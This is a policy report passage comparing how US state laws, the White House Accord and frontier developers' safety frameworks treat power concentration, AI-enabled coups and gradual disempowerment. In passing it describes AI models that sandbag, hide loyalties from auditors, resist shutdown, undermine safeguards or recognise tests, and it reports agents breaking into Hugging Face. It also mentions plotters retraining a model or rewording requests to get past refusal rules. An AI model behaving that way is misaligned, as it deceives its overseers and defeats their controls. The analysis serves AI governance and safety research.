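California's AI law requires large developers to let covered employees report concerns anonymously. Officers and directors see the reports every quarter, but anyone accused of wrongdoing in a report does not receive it. The rules cover only employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents, and only concerns about catastrophic risk or violations of the AI law. An engineer on another team who discovered plans for a coup would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects employees who report lawbreaking. New York's final law has no whistleblower protections or third-party audits, as MultiState notes.

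New York instead requires large developers to name their owners. Privately held developers must list everyone with a stake of 5% or more, but publicly traded ones must list only those with 50% or more, so a founder who controlled a public company through special voting shares might not appear. The Illinois Senate's version contains the same rule. At the Illinois signing, Pritzker warned against letting "a handful of actors" evade accountability, according to the Daily Herald. The list of owners could help identify such people, but it does not limit what they may do.

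Illinois is the first state to require independent safety audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). In the Senate's version, auditors check whether a company follows the law and whether the responsible senior staff have enough authority, but they do not look for risks outside the definition.

California's plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster, comes closer to addressing market concentration than anything else in these laws. It would let researchers and others use computing power without renting it from a dominant cloud company. The plan depends on funding from the legislature, and the cluster would have to be very large to affect the market for training frontier models.

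### Federal proposals and the White House Accord

None of the three state laws names power concentration as a risk, though one of the many other bills of 2026 may. At the federal level, OpenAI's proposal for a national framework, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), opens with concerns about cyber offence, biological misuse, autonomy, alignment and "other threats to national security". The last category is broad enough to cover almost anything, including a coup. On 2 June, the date of the proposal, President Donald Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary review of advanced models before release. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) describes the order's other main parts as a cybersecurity clearinghouse, new directives on defending federal agencies, and more hiring with the help of AI.

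On 29 September 2026 Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with six executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* describes the accord as one page long and unenforceable in court, although Trump called it "morally binding". Each company promises to monitor its models, have an internal team check its controls, bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and put an independent board committee in charge of oversight.

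None of these four commitments mentions power concentration, AI-enabled coups or a gradual loss of human influence. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the commitment on monitoring, which covers "areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical threats" and unintended hacking. The word "like" allows a company to add other dangers but does not require it to.

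The signatories also want companies to ensure that their technology "behaves as intended". This would help against a model that escaped its operators' control, but not against one that followed a plotter's instructions. The board committee, like the board oversight in the EU Code, is more promising, provided its directors are independent. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord does not appoint a common auditor or set a single testing method.

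Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes the terms as instructing companies to police themselves. This is a serious weakness in guarding against power concentration, because Davidson et al. worry most about heads of state and heads of AI companies. The signatories do accept that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops.

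## OpenAI's five criteria for a tracked risk

AI companies were regulating themselves through developer frameworks long before the Accord. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out five criteria a risk must meet before the company tracks it. OpenAI tracks none of the three risks. Gradual disempowerment and market concentration each fail at least one criterion, but AI-enabled coups could meet most of them.

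### Which version applies

The current text is version 2, from 15 April 2025, which replaced a trial version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023). OpenAI told reporters in August 2026, a month after its agents broke into Hugging Face, that it was rewriting the document, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that outside organisations will take part and that OpenAI had dissolved the team behind the framework in July.

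OpenAI's announcement, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), describes the changes to the framework in terms of monitoring, alignment and security. These mainly protect against a model that misbehaves, so the new version may still leave out the three risks. OpenAI does not appear to have published that version by the end of November 2026. It was still using the 2025 text on 1 September, when it announced in *Path to Astra* that a new model, Astra, had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. In 2025 OpenAI had written that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level.

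### The criteria and the two lists

The framework is organised around what models can do. OpenAI first considers whether a capability creates a real risk of severe harm. It then makes the capability a Tracked Category if the risk meets five criteria, which OpenAI drew partly from Meta's framework:

1. **Plausible.** It is possible to identify "a causal pathway for a severe harm" that frontier AI enables.
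2. **Measurable.** OpenAI can build or adopt tests of capabilities that "closely track the potential for the severe harm".
3. **Severe.** A plausible scenario leads to "the death or grave injury of thousands of people", or to economic damage worth hundreds of billions of dollars.
4. **Net new.** Without frontier AI, existing tools, such as those of 2021, could not produce the outcome "at that scale, by that threat actor, or for that cost".
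5. **Instantaneous or irremediable.** People feel the harm at once, or it is inevitable because of "a lack of feasible measures to remediate".

The severity threshold is much higher than in the three state laws, although "economic damage" is broader than the property loss those laws require. The 2023 version gave no number of deaths and explicitly included existential risk.

Each Tracked Category has two thresholds. A model that reaches "High" needs safeguards before release. A model that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development, and OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. Tracked risks are therefore at level 4. Capabilities that do not meet the criteria but could still contribute to severe harm can become Research Categories.

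| Category | Status | What OpenAI looks for |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Tracked | High: helping a novice create a known biological or chemical threat |
| Cybersecurity | Tracked | High: automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of important vulnerabilities |
| AI self-improvement | Tracked | High: an effect like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant |
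| Long-range autonomy | Research | Carrying out a long series of harmful actions without human direction |
| Sandbagging | Research | Behaving differently in tests from how it behaves in real use |
| Autonomous replication and adaptation | Research | Surviving, copying itself, resisting shutdown and acquiring resources |
| Undermining safeguards | Research | Deceiving overseers or sabotaging protections |
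| Nuclear and radiological | Research | Helping someone create a radiological threat or get closer to a nuclear one |

### Testing the three risks

The framework does not mention any of the three risks. The ratings below are an unofficial reading of its definitions.

| Criterion | Gradual disempowerment | AI-enabled coup | Market concentration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Yes. Kulveit and colleagues describe a pathway, though critics dispute it | Yes. Forethought describes three | Partly. A fault in a dominant model could do great damage, but high prices alone probably would not |
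| Measurable | No. Testing a model does not show whether people are losing influence | Partly. Testers can look for hacking skill or hidden goals, but not for a leader's intentions | No. Market shares are measurable, but not by testing a model |
| Severe | Yes in the harsher outcome, unclear if people stay comfortable but lose their say | Yes if there is heavy fighting or economic collapse, unclear if the coup is bloodless | Possibly, through economic damage |
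| Net new | Yes. The tools of 2021 could not replace human judgement across a society | Yes. Plotters in 2021 still needed willing soldiers and officials | No. A few firms already dominated chips and cloud computing in 2021 |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Depends on the meaning of "irremediable" | Yes. The effect is immediate and may be permanent | Mostly no. Authorities can regulate firms or break them up |

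Gradual disempowerment clearly fails on measurability. A tester can find out whether a model does an accountant's job well, but not whether accountants will then lose influence, because that depends on employers, voters and governments. Two countries could use the same model with very different results. AI's share of GDP, one of the indicators Kulveit and colleagues suggest, measures the economy rather than the model, and would rise only after companies had adopted AI.

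OpenAI is more flexible about measurement for AI self-improvement. The High threshold concerns a model's effect on OpenAI's own researchers, compared with how they worked in 2024. One way to reach Critical is to develop a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months in a row. In both cases, OpenAI measures the model's effect on an organisation that uses it. A similar threshold for gradual disempowerment might be a model's ability to run a large company or a ministry for months without human staff. Meeting that threshold would show that people had become replaceable, but not that they had lost influence, so it would probably not track the harm as closely as OpenAI requires.

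The last criterion is harder to apply. Gradual disempowerment is not instantaneous, so it would have to be irremediable to qualify. The end state, in which people have no realistic way to regain influence, is irremediable by definition. But judging by the end state makes the criterion too easy to meet, because almost any slow harm has some imaginable point of no return. If the outcome is instead an early loss of jobs or bargaining power, governments still have remedies, such as taxes and limits on automation.

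The answer also depends on what counts as "feasible". A government might be technically able to reserve certain jobs for people, yet have no reason to do so once it no longer needs their work. Kulveit and colleagues would probably say the remedy was no longer feasible. The critic who expects leaders to notice the problem and strike a deal would disagree.

OpenAI seems to apply its "instantaneous or irremediable" criterion strictly. The 2023 version of its Preparedness Framework tracked persuasion, a model's ability to change people's beliefs and behaviour, but version 2 dropped it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, could find only one technical reason for the change, that the harm was neither instantaneous nor irremediable.

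### Why OpenAI does not track coups

OpenAI gives no reason for leaving coups out, and at least part of the risk seems measurable. OpenAI assesses biological risk by testing whether a model can help someone make a weapon, without predicting whether any terrorist will try. It could similarly test whether a model can plan how to seize a capital, command robots in place of soldiers or hide a loyalty from auditors, without having to predict which leader would use it.

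Coups can count as "net new" even though they are very old, because OpenAI's definition considers who could cause the outcome and at what cost. A chief executive with no army could not have seized a state in 2021. Coups less clearly meet the severity criterion, since a bloodless coup might kill nobody and there is no agreed monetary value for an election it prevents. Even so, OpenAI requires only one plausible scenario that is severe enough, and a coup that met armed resistance could easily kill thousands.

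One possible explanation is that OpenAI thinks it already covers coups by tracking some of the capabilities that plotters would combine. For example, it justifies the Critical cyber threshold partly by the danger of "unilateral actors" hacking military systems, which is close to Forethought's example of plotters who take over an army's robots.

Another explanation is that the safeguards are mainly aimed at outsiders. The framework's examples of malicious users are professional hackers and terrorists. One suggested safeguard is "trust-based access", under which OpenAI gives its strongest capabilities only to users it considers trustworthy. This makes sense for cyberattacks, but a head of state would probably count as a trusted customer. Restricting a powerful model to a few users is also a small step towards the exclusive access that worries Davidson and his co-authors.

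OpenAI recognises the danger from insiders. It requires protections at the Critical level to withstand malicious actors inside and outside the company, and it limits which staff can access its models. The weak point is at the top, where the chief executive, or someone the chief executive chooses, makes the final decisions on safeguards and release. The same person appoints the Safety Advisory Group, which reviews test results and recommends safeguards, and can make decisions without it. Only the board of directors can overrule these decisions.

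The monitoring that OpenAI strengthened in 2026 might not fill this gap. OpenAI says it monitors for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards. An executive with permission to use the model could ask it for a plan to replace a government's officials without doing any of these things.

Secret loyalties fit the framework better. A model that hid its loyalty during tests would be sandbagging, and one that planted weaknesses in safety software would be undermining safeguards, both of which are Research Categories. If OpenAI finds that a model with High or Critical capability can undermine safeguards, it must show that the safeguards would still hold. But it could do this without finding out whether the model was secretly loyal to anyone.

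AI-enabled coups therefore get no level in the Preparedness Framework, and neither do gradual disempowerment and market concentration.

### What happens to risks that fail

If a risk does not meet the criteria, OpenAI can still make it a Research Category. OpenAI then commits to work out how the harm could happen, develop better tests and publish summaries where feasible. The Safety Advisory Group receives regular reviews and decides whether the evidence justifies a change in practice. A Research Category is roughly level 3, because OpenAI has to study the risk but no fixed limit applies.

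Gradual disempowerment fits part of the list's stated purpose quite well, because the list includes capabilities that need more research before anyone can measure them rigorously. OpenAI would have to tie the risk to a particular capability, such as running an organisation without staff. It is allowed but not required to add such a category.

OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework. In the 2023 version, a model reached Critical if its content could persuade almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests. OpenAI now deals with persuasion through its Model Spec (which describes how its models should behave), a ban on using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse. It argues that the risk does not meet its definition of severe harm and that many of the problems need solutions "at a systemic or societal level". The second argument would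 apply even more strongly to gradual disempowerment, because much of the remedy depends on governments and employers.

Regulation later led OpenAI to address persuasion again in a different document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company complies with California's law and the EU Code of Practice. When OpenAI published this framework in May 2026, it called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach (OpenAI, 2026), so the newer document does not replace the older one.

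The *Frontier Governance Framework* covers the EU Code's four specified systemic risks, including harmful manipulation, so the Code has put persuasion back on OpenAI's list. OpenAI still treats manipulation less thoroughly than the other three risks. It sets out three tiers of capability with examples for each of those, but no such tiers for manipulation. It calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and says that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand.

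OpenAI's document is its public summary for the Code. It does not mention concentration of power or indicate whether the company considered and rejected it. Its definition of loss of control closely follows the Code's and leaves out a slow handover of control for the same reason. The *Frontier Governance Framework* also sets no level for any of the three risks.

### The charter and other commitments

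OpenAI made its most direct commitment on power in its 2018 charter, where it promised to avoid enabling uses of AI that would "unduly concentrate power". This could apply to a customer planning a coup and to OpenAI's own dominance of the market. But the charter does not define "unduly", require an assessment or set a limit, so if it were a risk list, it would put power concentration only at level 1.

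The ban on political campaigning and lobbying is more specific, though it covers only one route to power. It could stop a customer from using ChatGPT to produce election propaganda, but it does not address a government replacing its civil servants with AI or a company replacing its staff. In October 2026 OpenAI also made human agency one of the five values in its Model Spec, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*.

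At the end of November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman published a post on superintelligence, AI that far surpasses people. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* quotes their belief that AI should "maximize human empowerment" and keep people in control of the future. They proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities. Developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. They suggested comparing models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests.

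These limits could help prevent loss of control, but gradual disempowerment may not require superintelligence. AI that is about as capable as a human worker and much cheaper could be enough. Altman and Brockman also argued that competition helps stop power from concentrating in one organisation. That is a reasonable answer to market concentration, but Kulveit and colleagues see competition as one of the main reasons companies would replace people with AI. A competitive market with ten AI suppliers might therefore speed up gradual disempowerment.

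### The case for a short list, and its critics

The best argument for the criteria is that a tracked risk can lead a company to stop work. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced on 7 August that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in Astra. It required monitoring whenever Astra used tools and kept many Astra workloads on hold until they met stricter security standards. Its staff could act because the threshold described something they could test, the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. An engineer could not use a threshold such as "people have lost meaningful influence" to decide whether to stop a training run.

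Safeguards are also expensive. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of running the monitored models. A longer list of vaguely defined risks could take money and attention away from dangers that testers already know how to find. Another advantage of written criteria is that outsiders can apply them and question the results.

A short list does not guarantee good protection even for the risks on it. The Next Web reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had not run monitoring on the model that broke into Hugging Face because it had underestimated the model. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, Zach Stein-Perlman of AI Lab Watch had already written that version 2 was clearer than the first version, but he thought it was not much of a commitment because OpenAI generally did not say how certain it must be that a safeguard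 works. Adding coups to the list would still leave that level of certainty unspecified.

Most of the published criticism of the criteria concerns persuasion. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported objections from outside experts, including the AI researcher Oren Etzioni. Mowshowitz agreed that society has to deal with many forms of persuasion, but thought no social response could cope with a model able to persuade almost anyone of almost anything. He argued that a preparedness framework should track dangers long before they become problems, and that OpenAI's covers only specific, named and measurable threats. He also asked o3, one of OpenAI's own models, to assess the company's reasoning. Its answer described the argument as "logically coherent but strategically unconvincing" and recommended making persuasion at least a Research Category.

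His objection about timing applies to gradual disempowerment too, because the process could be well advanced before anyone can measure it reliably. But OpenAI can study a risk that it cannot yet measure. It lists nuclear and radiological capability as a Research Category, for example, while acknowledging that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. Measurement problems may explain why gradual disempowerment is not a Tracked Category, but not why it is missing from the research list.

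## Other developers' thresholds, and rules for what models may do

None of the frameworks from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI has a risk category for gradual disempowerment, AI-enabled coups or market concentration. Anthropic comes closest. It watches for AI that can automate research, partly because very fast research could upset the global balance of power, and it recommends controls that would restrict even a company's chief executive. In a separate document, it tells its models to refuse to help anyone seize power illegitimately.

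### Risk categories in five frameworks

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers with such policies. The table below covers Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) and the framework that xAI (2026) published in June. Microsoft's framework is separate from the document of the same title that OpenAI wrote for California's law and the EU Code.

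| Developer | Date | Risk categories | Power concentration, coups or gradual disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 8 July 2026 (version 3.4) | Known chemical and biological weapons; novel chemical and biological weapons; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research | A remark on the "global balance of power" in the research category |
| Google | 17 April 2026 (version 3.1) | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; cyberattack; harmful manipulation; automated AI research and misalignment | A remark on "structural risks" in the research category |
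| Meta | April 2026 (version 2) | Chemical and biological; cybersecurity; loss of control | Not a category; harms that "unfold gradually" go to other company processes |
| Microsoft | February 2026 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattack; advanced autonomy; loss of control; harmful manipulation | Absent |
| xAI | 30 June 2026 | The four specified systemic risks of the EU Code | Not a category |

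Regulation explains part of this pattern. The December 2025 version of xAI's framework (xAI, 2025) had only two categories, malicious use and loss of control. Six months later, xAI had switched to the EU Code's four compulsory risks. Microsoft added loss of control and harmful manipulation in February 2026, and its change log cites the Code and the laws of California and New York. Neither company created a category for concentration of power, which the Code gives only as an example. Microsoft has not yet set thresholds for the two risks it added and writes that it is still researching how to test for them, so a company can evidently list a risk before it knows how to measure it.

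Anthropic's definition of catastrophic risk gives "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems" as examples and sets no minimum number of deaths. A coup in a nuclear-armed state and the worst outcome of gradual disempowerment would both fit. But Anthropic limits the policy to the catastrophic risks it gives the highest priority and leaves other concerns to its usage policy and its research on societal impacts. Every three to six months it must publish a Risk Report that includes its criteria for choosing which threats to assess, so outsiders can check its reasons for leaving a threat out.

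Meta gives the clearest reason for excluding gradual disempowerment. Its four criteria for including a risk are nearly the same as OpenAI's, and one requires the harm to be instantaneous or irremediable. Meta acknowledges that some catastrophic harms will fail this test because they unfold gradually or people can partly remedy them. It calls such harms serious and leaves them to other safety processes.

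Meta's criteria explain the absence of coups from its risk list much less well than OpenAI's do. Meta doesn't separately require that a risk be measurable, although it must be able to simulate a scenario that leads to the harm. A test team could simulate parts of a coup, such as planning how to capture a capital. Meta also sets no number of deaths or dollars for "catastrophic", so a bloodless coup could qualify more easily than under OpenAI's criteria. Meta promises to include any other risk that its own threat modelling identifies and that meets all four criteria.

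Google has an exploratory threshold for harmful manipulation, the risk that OpenAI dropped from its Preparedness Framework. Google keeps the risk on its list but argues against very expensive security for the model, because such harm spreads more slowly than other kinds and society can defend itself. It could treat gradual disempowerment the same way, with a lower level of protection because there is more time to respond.

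Of the five, Microsoft comes closest to testing whether AI could replace people in general. It rates a model High for advanced autonomy if the model can do a range of general tasks that would take a person several days, and can recover from complex errors. Microsoft then requires further review, protection against theft and other safeguards. These measures keep the model away from criminals, but they would not stop an employer who had bought access lawfully from replacing office workers with it.

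### Automated AI research

Four of the five companies watch for AI that can take over AI research. This ability bears fairly directly on power, because a company whose models could do its research might pull far ahead of its rivals. Davidson and his co-authors rate the risk of a coup as much higher when one project has a large lead. The company would also need fewer human researchers, so there would be fewer people who might notice a plot and report it.

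| Developer | What the company watches for | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Models that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five, or a doubling in the pace of AI progress that automation plausibly explains | Threats to international security and "rapid disruptions to the global balance of power" |
| Google, acceleration | AI use that has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past | Theft of such a model could weaken society's ability to adapt to and govern AI |
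| Google, automation | Models that can do the work of any Google team improving AI, at about the same cost | Anyone with enough computing power could soon reach much stronger capabilities |
| Microsoft | Models that can automate all AI research and development at a fraction of the cost of human labour | National security and public safety |
| Meta | New capabilities that emerge faster than the company can evaluate them | Loss of control |

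Only Anthropic mentions power. It lists energy, robotics, weapons development and AI itself as fields where fast progress could upset the "global balance of power". For now, though, it tests only for automated AI research, which it finds easier to assess. The phrase suggests rivalry between countries more than a faction taking over one of them, but a sudden technological lead could help either a country or a faction.

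Anthropic counts progress as doubled when two years of normal progress fit into one. In its example, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year, for a combined factor of 3 × 3 = 9. At double the rate, the factor would be 9 × 9 = 81. Anthropic (2026) explains that readers could have taken an earlier wording to mean doubling researchers' productivity, which would not necessarily double the rate of progress. In July it changed the threshold again. The company does not count the threshold as crossed if AI tools only offset a slowdown that has other causes, leaving overall progress level. Anthropic admits that the threshold has been difficult to put into practice, even though it concerns work the company can observe internally.

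### Controls on the chief executive

Developer frameworks usually treat insiders as people who might steal a model. At the threshold for automated research, Anthropic also considers insiders who might misuse one. It recommends that a developer be able to argue convincingly that even staff "with maximal levels of access" could not use its models to cause catastrophic harm. That would probably require an internal usage policy, with controls or monitoring to stop anyone, "up to and including the company's CEO", from getting around it. Anthropic notes that internal tools have fewer restrictions than products and that someone might modify a model without authorisation. Forethought's scenarios of exclusive access and secret loyalties depend on these weaknesses, although Anthropic does not mention coups.

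The controls on the chief executive are recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic writes that it cannot commit to following them unilaterally. Its own, narrower plan is to keep records of all critical AI development work and use AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by insiders, including AI systems, and for training data that conflicts with the published principles for its models. Such a search could catch someone trying to give a model a hidden loyalty. The plan is a change from May 2025, when Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers its security standard had to withstand, saying that the models of the time did not warrant that protection.

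Anthropic makes a firmer commitment for when it is clearly ahead. If it has or will soon have a model past the research threshold, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match that model, it will delay development and deployment as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The commitment ends once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.

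Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the policy, make the final judgement on whether a risk assessment is adequate. This is the weak point, as it is at OpenAI, because the controls would depend partly on the person they are supposed to restrain. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, normally learn of the decision afterwards. The company needs their approval only when it relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risks its rivals already pose.

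Other people can still raise concerns. At least 200 employees see each Risk Report without redactions, and the Trust can ask for an external review and must approve the reviewers. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis of the February 2026 rewrite, GovAI welcomes the added transparency but points out that the reports still rely largely on what the company says about itself.

Google is less concerned about insiders. It monitors for future risks but considers background checks and access restrictions sufficient for its current misuse thresholds. It requires safeguards against misuse only when it releases a model outside the company. Once a model passes a research threshold, Google also requires safeguards for high-risk internal use and recommends security measures that stop anyone from gaining access alone. These measures would make it harder for an executive to take sole control of a model.

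Power concentration is at level 1 in Anthropic's policy because the company cites the balance of power when it explains the research threshold. The threshold triggers action, but Anthropic could take all the required steps without asking who might gain power. AI-enabled coups get no level because the policy does not describe a seizure of power. Gradual disempowerment and market concentration get no level either. In Google's framework, the term "structural risks" is too general to give any of these risks a level. The risk categories of Meta, Microsoft and xAI also give them no level.

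### A model that refuses

Anthropic wants its Claude models to be able to refuse to help with a coup, as soldiers and officials can. In January 2026 it published a constitution that sets out how the models should think and behave, and it uses this document to shape them. One section covers concentrated power.

*Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an article in the California Law Review, quotes an instruction in Anthropic's constitution for Claude to refuse "actions that would help concentrate power in illegitimate ways", even if Anthropic asks for them. The constitution compares this to a soldier refusing to fire on peaceful protesters. Anthropic also counts a global takeover, whether by AI or by a group of people, including its own employees, among the most catastrophic outcomes it can imagine. In extreme cases, an absolute rule applies that Claude must not help anyone seize illegitimate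 control, whatever reasons they give.

An interior minister might ask an AI assistant, in one session, for a decree that postpones an election, then for a list of judges likely to object, then for a police rota that puts loyal units around parliament. A model that follows the rule should stop helping once the purpose is clear. If the minister gave each task to a different session, the police rota would look like ordinary office work. A human clerk might have heard rumours about the plan, but the model may have no information from outside its session.

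The model must also judge what is legitimate. This is easy when tanks surround a parliament, but much harder in Forethought's example of a popular president who replaces officials with loyal AI systems while the courts allow it. A model that refuses too readily might obstruct an elected government that is entitled to reorganise its ministries, but one that allows whatever the courts permit gives no protection once the courts have given in.

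AI refusal also fails differently from human refusal, because copies of one model will mostly decide alike. Soldiers make up their own minds, so among ten thousand of them some will refuse whatever their officers tell them. If a model's training has worked, no copy will help a plotter, but a plotter who retrains the model or finds wording that gets past the rule may gain the help of every copy at once. Buying models from several suppliers, as Davidson and his co-authors suggest governments do, would make this kind of failure less likely.

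### How the rule differs from a threshold

A capability threshold governs what a company does, usually before release, while the refusal rule applies to the model's behavior once people are using it. Anthropic has no test-score threshold that would require it to hold Claude back if Claude proved too willing to help a plotter.

However, Anthropic can tell the model not to take part in a coup without having to predict how likely one is or decide which capability makes one possible. The rule can therefore cover a danger that would be hard to turn into a threshold.

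This report's scale measures what a document requires of companies or regulators, so it fits the constitution badly. If the constitution were treated as a risk list, power concentration and AI-enabled coups would be at level 1. It describes both as serious dangers, but its rule applies to Claude and does not require Anthropic to assess the risk.

Human agency, one of the values in OpenAI's Model Spec, is broader than a ban on helping with coups and could apply to a user who gradually hands over personal decisions to a chatbot. But unlike an absolute rule, a value usually has to be weighed against other values.

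Meta also plans to publish a model spec covering honesty, the refusal of requests, acceptance of shutdown and a "lack of coercive power-seeking behavior". The last item concerns models that seek power for themselves. A model that doesn't could still be very useful to a person seeking power.

None of these rules does much about gradual disempowerment, in which people may lose influence without any abuse of power for a rule about legitimacy to stop. When a bank replaces its loan officers or a ministry automates its correspondence, nobody makes an illegitimate request. A model would have to refuse ordinary, lawful work to slow the process down, and customers would probably move to a rival's model.

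### Models outside the rule

The people best placed to attempt a coup may not use the public version of a model. Anthropic says in its constitution that some of its models are "built for specialized uses that don’t fully fit this constitution". *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* calls this an extraordinary admission and concludes that the constitution does not govern the models Anthropic supplies to the US Department of Defense. On this view, the refusal rule applies to the consumer product and does not restrain Anthropic in its government contracts.

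The criticism is right about where the gap is, because the comparison with a soldier matters most for AI that does a soldier's work. A chatbot's refusal to help a student plan a coup adds little protection if an army uses a different model that would carry out the plan. However, the sentence about specialised models does not mention the military, and a model that does not "fully fit" the constitution might still follow the rule on power.

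Models for internal use raise a similar problem. Anthropic's recommendation on insiders takes into account that internal tools have fewer restrictions than products. Developers also commonly make versions of a model without refusals to test its capabilities, because refusals can hide a dangerous ability. Meta, for example, writes that its safety tests may use "helpful-only" models, which it has trained not to refuse. A company may therefore hold a version of its strongest model that would not refuse to help with a coup, and the protection then depends on who can access it.

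Meta regularly assesses the catastrophic risks of internal use and, where appropriate, gives the authorities a summary. Anthropic expects in its policy that AI systems within governments may eventually fall under its category for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings. That category covers sabotage by the AI system, so it would not cover a model that faithfully obeyed a minister with bad intentions.

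### Who can rewrite the rule

A company that trains a model to refuse can later retrain it to comply. An article in Lawfare argues that the word "constitution" is misleading for this reason. A real constitution protects people by limiting their ruler's power, and the article says Anthropic's document does not set out to do that. Belshaw complains on the blog *Open Thinkering* that Anthropic asks Claude to be a conscientious objector while no equivalent constraint applies to the company. The controls Anthropic recommends for chief executives would be such a constraint, but it has not committed to adopting them unconditionally.

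Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, sympathises with the worry about concentrated power but thinks it is far too early to make the constitution hard to amend, because it is at best a second draft on extremely difficult questions. He also notes that Anthropic does not specify who is in charge of changes or who must approve them. Under the stricter *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the board must approve any change to the policy in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and Anthropic must publish the new version by the day it takes effect. A similar procedure for the constitution's section on power would prevent one executive from quietly removing it. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, calls for outside supervision in the title of its article, *Claude's Constitution Needs a Bill of Rights and Oversight*.

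Yuval Shany, a professor of international law at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, is more favourable. In *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, he credits Anthropic with a real contribution to transparency in a field where secrecy is normal. He writes that many of the constitution's principles are broad, but that it ranks priorities, defines terms and gives examples that help people understand how Claude is supposed to make decisions. Because the constitution is public, journalists and employees could also notice if a later version dropped the rule on power, and ask the company why.

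The rule could also backfire if one group is going to gain a decisive lead whatever happens, because a model that refuses to help anyone take control may leave the outcome to a less scrupulous group with a more obedient model. But this argument assumes that nobody can prevent a winner-takes-all contest, and anyone could use it to justify taking power. An absolute rule also keeps the model from being talked into exceptions.

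### Testing whether models comply

*Three Ways to Make Claude's Constitution Better*, a post on the forum LessWrong, asks Anthropic for more evidence on whether Claude follows its written rules. It suggests training a model on one section of the constitution and checking whether its behaviour improves. It also asks for more data on unusual cases, such as what Claude should do when the people giving it orders have no right to do so. When Claude disagrees with Anthropic, it may only object and decline to take part. The post points out that these limits do not apply if Claude has good reason to think that a mercenary group has stolen it, and calls the expected behaviour in such cases "extremely unclear".

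A coup by company insiders could fall into this unclear area. If a chief executive used Claude against the board's wishes, Claude would have to decide whether the orders it received still came from Anthropic. Refusing would be the safe choice either way. It is much harder to say whether Claude should also warn someone, because a model that reports on its users could do damage if it misunderstood the situation.

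Meta has promised to test how closely its models follow its planned model spec and to publish the results in its preparedness reports. Its *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* covers the model's general behaviour but treats it as outside the framework's catastrophic risks. A poor result on behaviour might still influence a release decision, but it would not automatically trigger the framework's safeguards. As part of its response to automated research, Anthropic plans to assess Claude's behaviour systematically, including by trying to trick its own auditing methods.

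A convincing test of the refusal rule would have to involve more than asking a chatbot to plan a coup. Testers could place the model in a simulated ministry, give it weeks of routine work and make the orders gradually less lawful, to see when it refuses. They could repeat this with the versions that companies use internally or supply to governments. Even then, a model might behave well because it recognised the test. Meta lists this ability, which researchers call evaluation awareness, among the capabilities that could lead to loss of control.

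## Regulators and official lists that do cover slow or diffuse harms

Some regulators already require companies to assess harms that build up slowly and have no single culprit. Under the European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA), the largest online platforms must assess every year how they affect public debate and elections, regardless of how capable their technology is. The UK government keeps a separate list of slow risks, and competition authorities have measured market concentration for decades. Official lists can therefore include diffuse harms, but the resulting assessments can be weak, as some have been under the DSA.

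### Civic discourse under the Digital Services Act

Article 34 of the European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) applies to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of its population. Their providers must "diligently identify, analyse and assess" systemic risks that stem from the design, functioning or use of their services. The Act does not define systemic risk in general, but it names four areas that every assessment must cover:

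- illegal content
- fundamental rights
- civic discourse, elections and public security
- gender-based violence, public health, the protection of minors, and physical and mental well-being.

Companies must repeat the assessment each year and before they launch any feature likely to have a critical impact on these risks.

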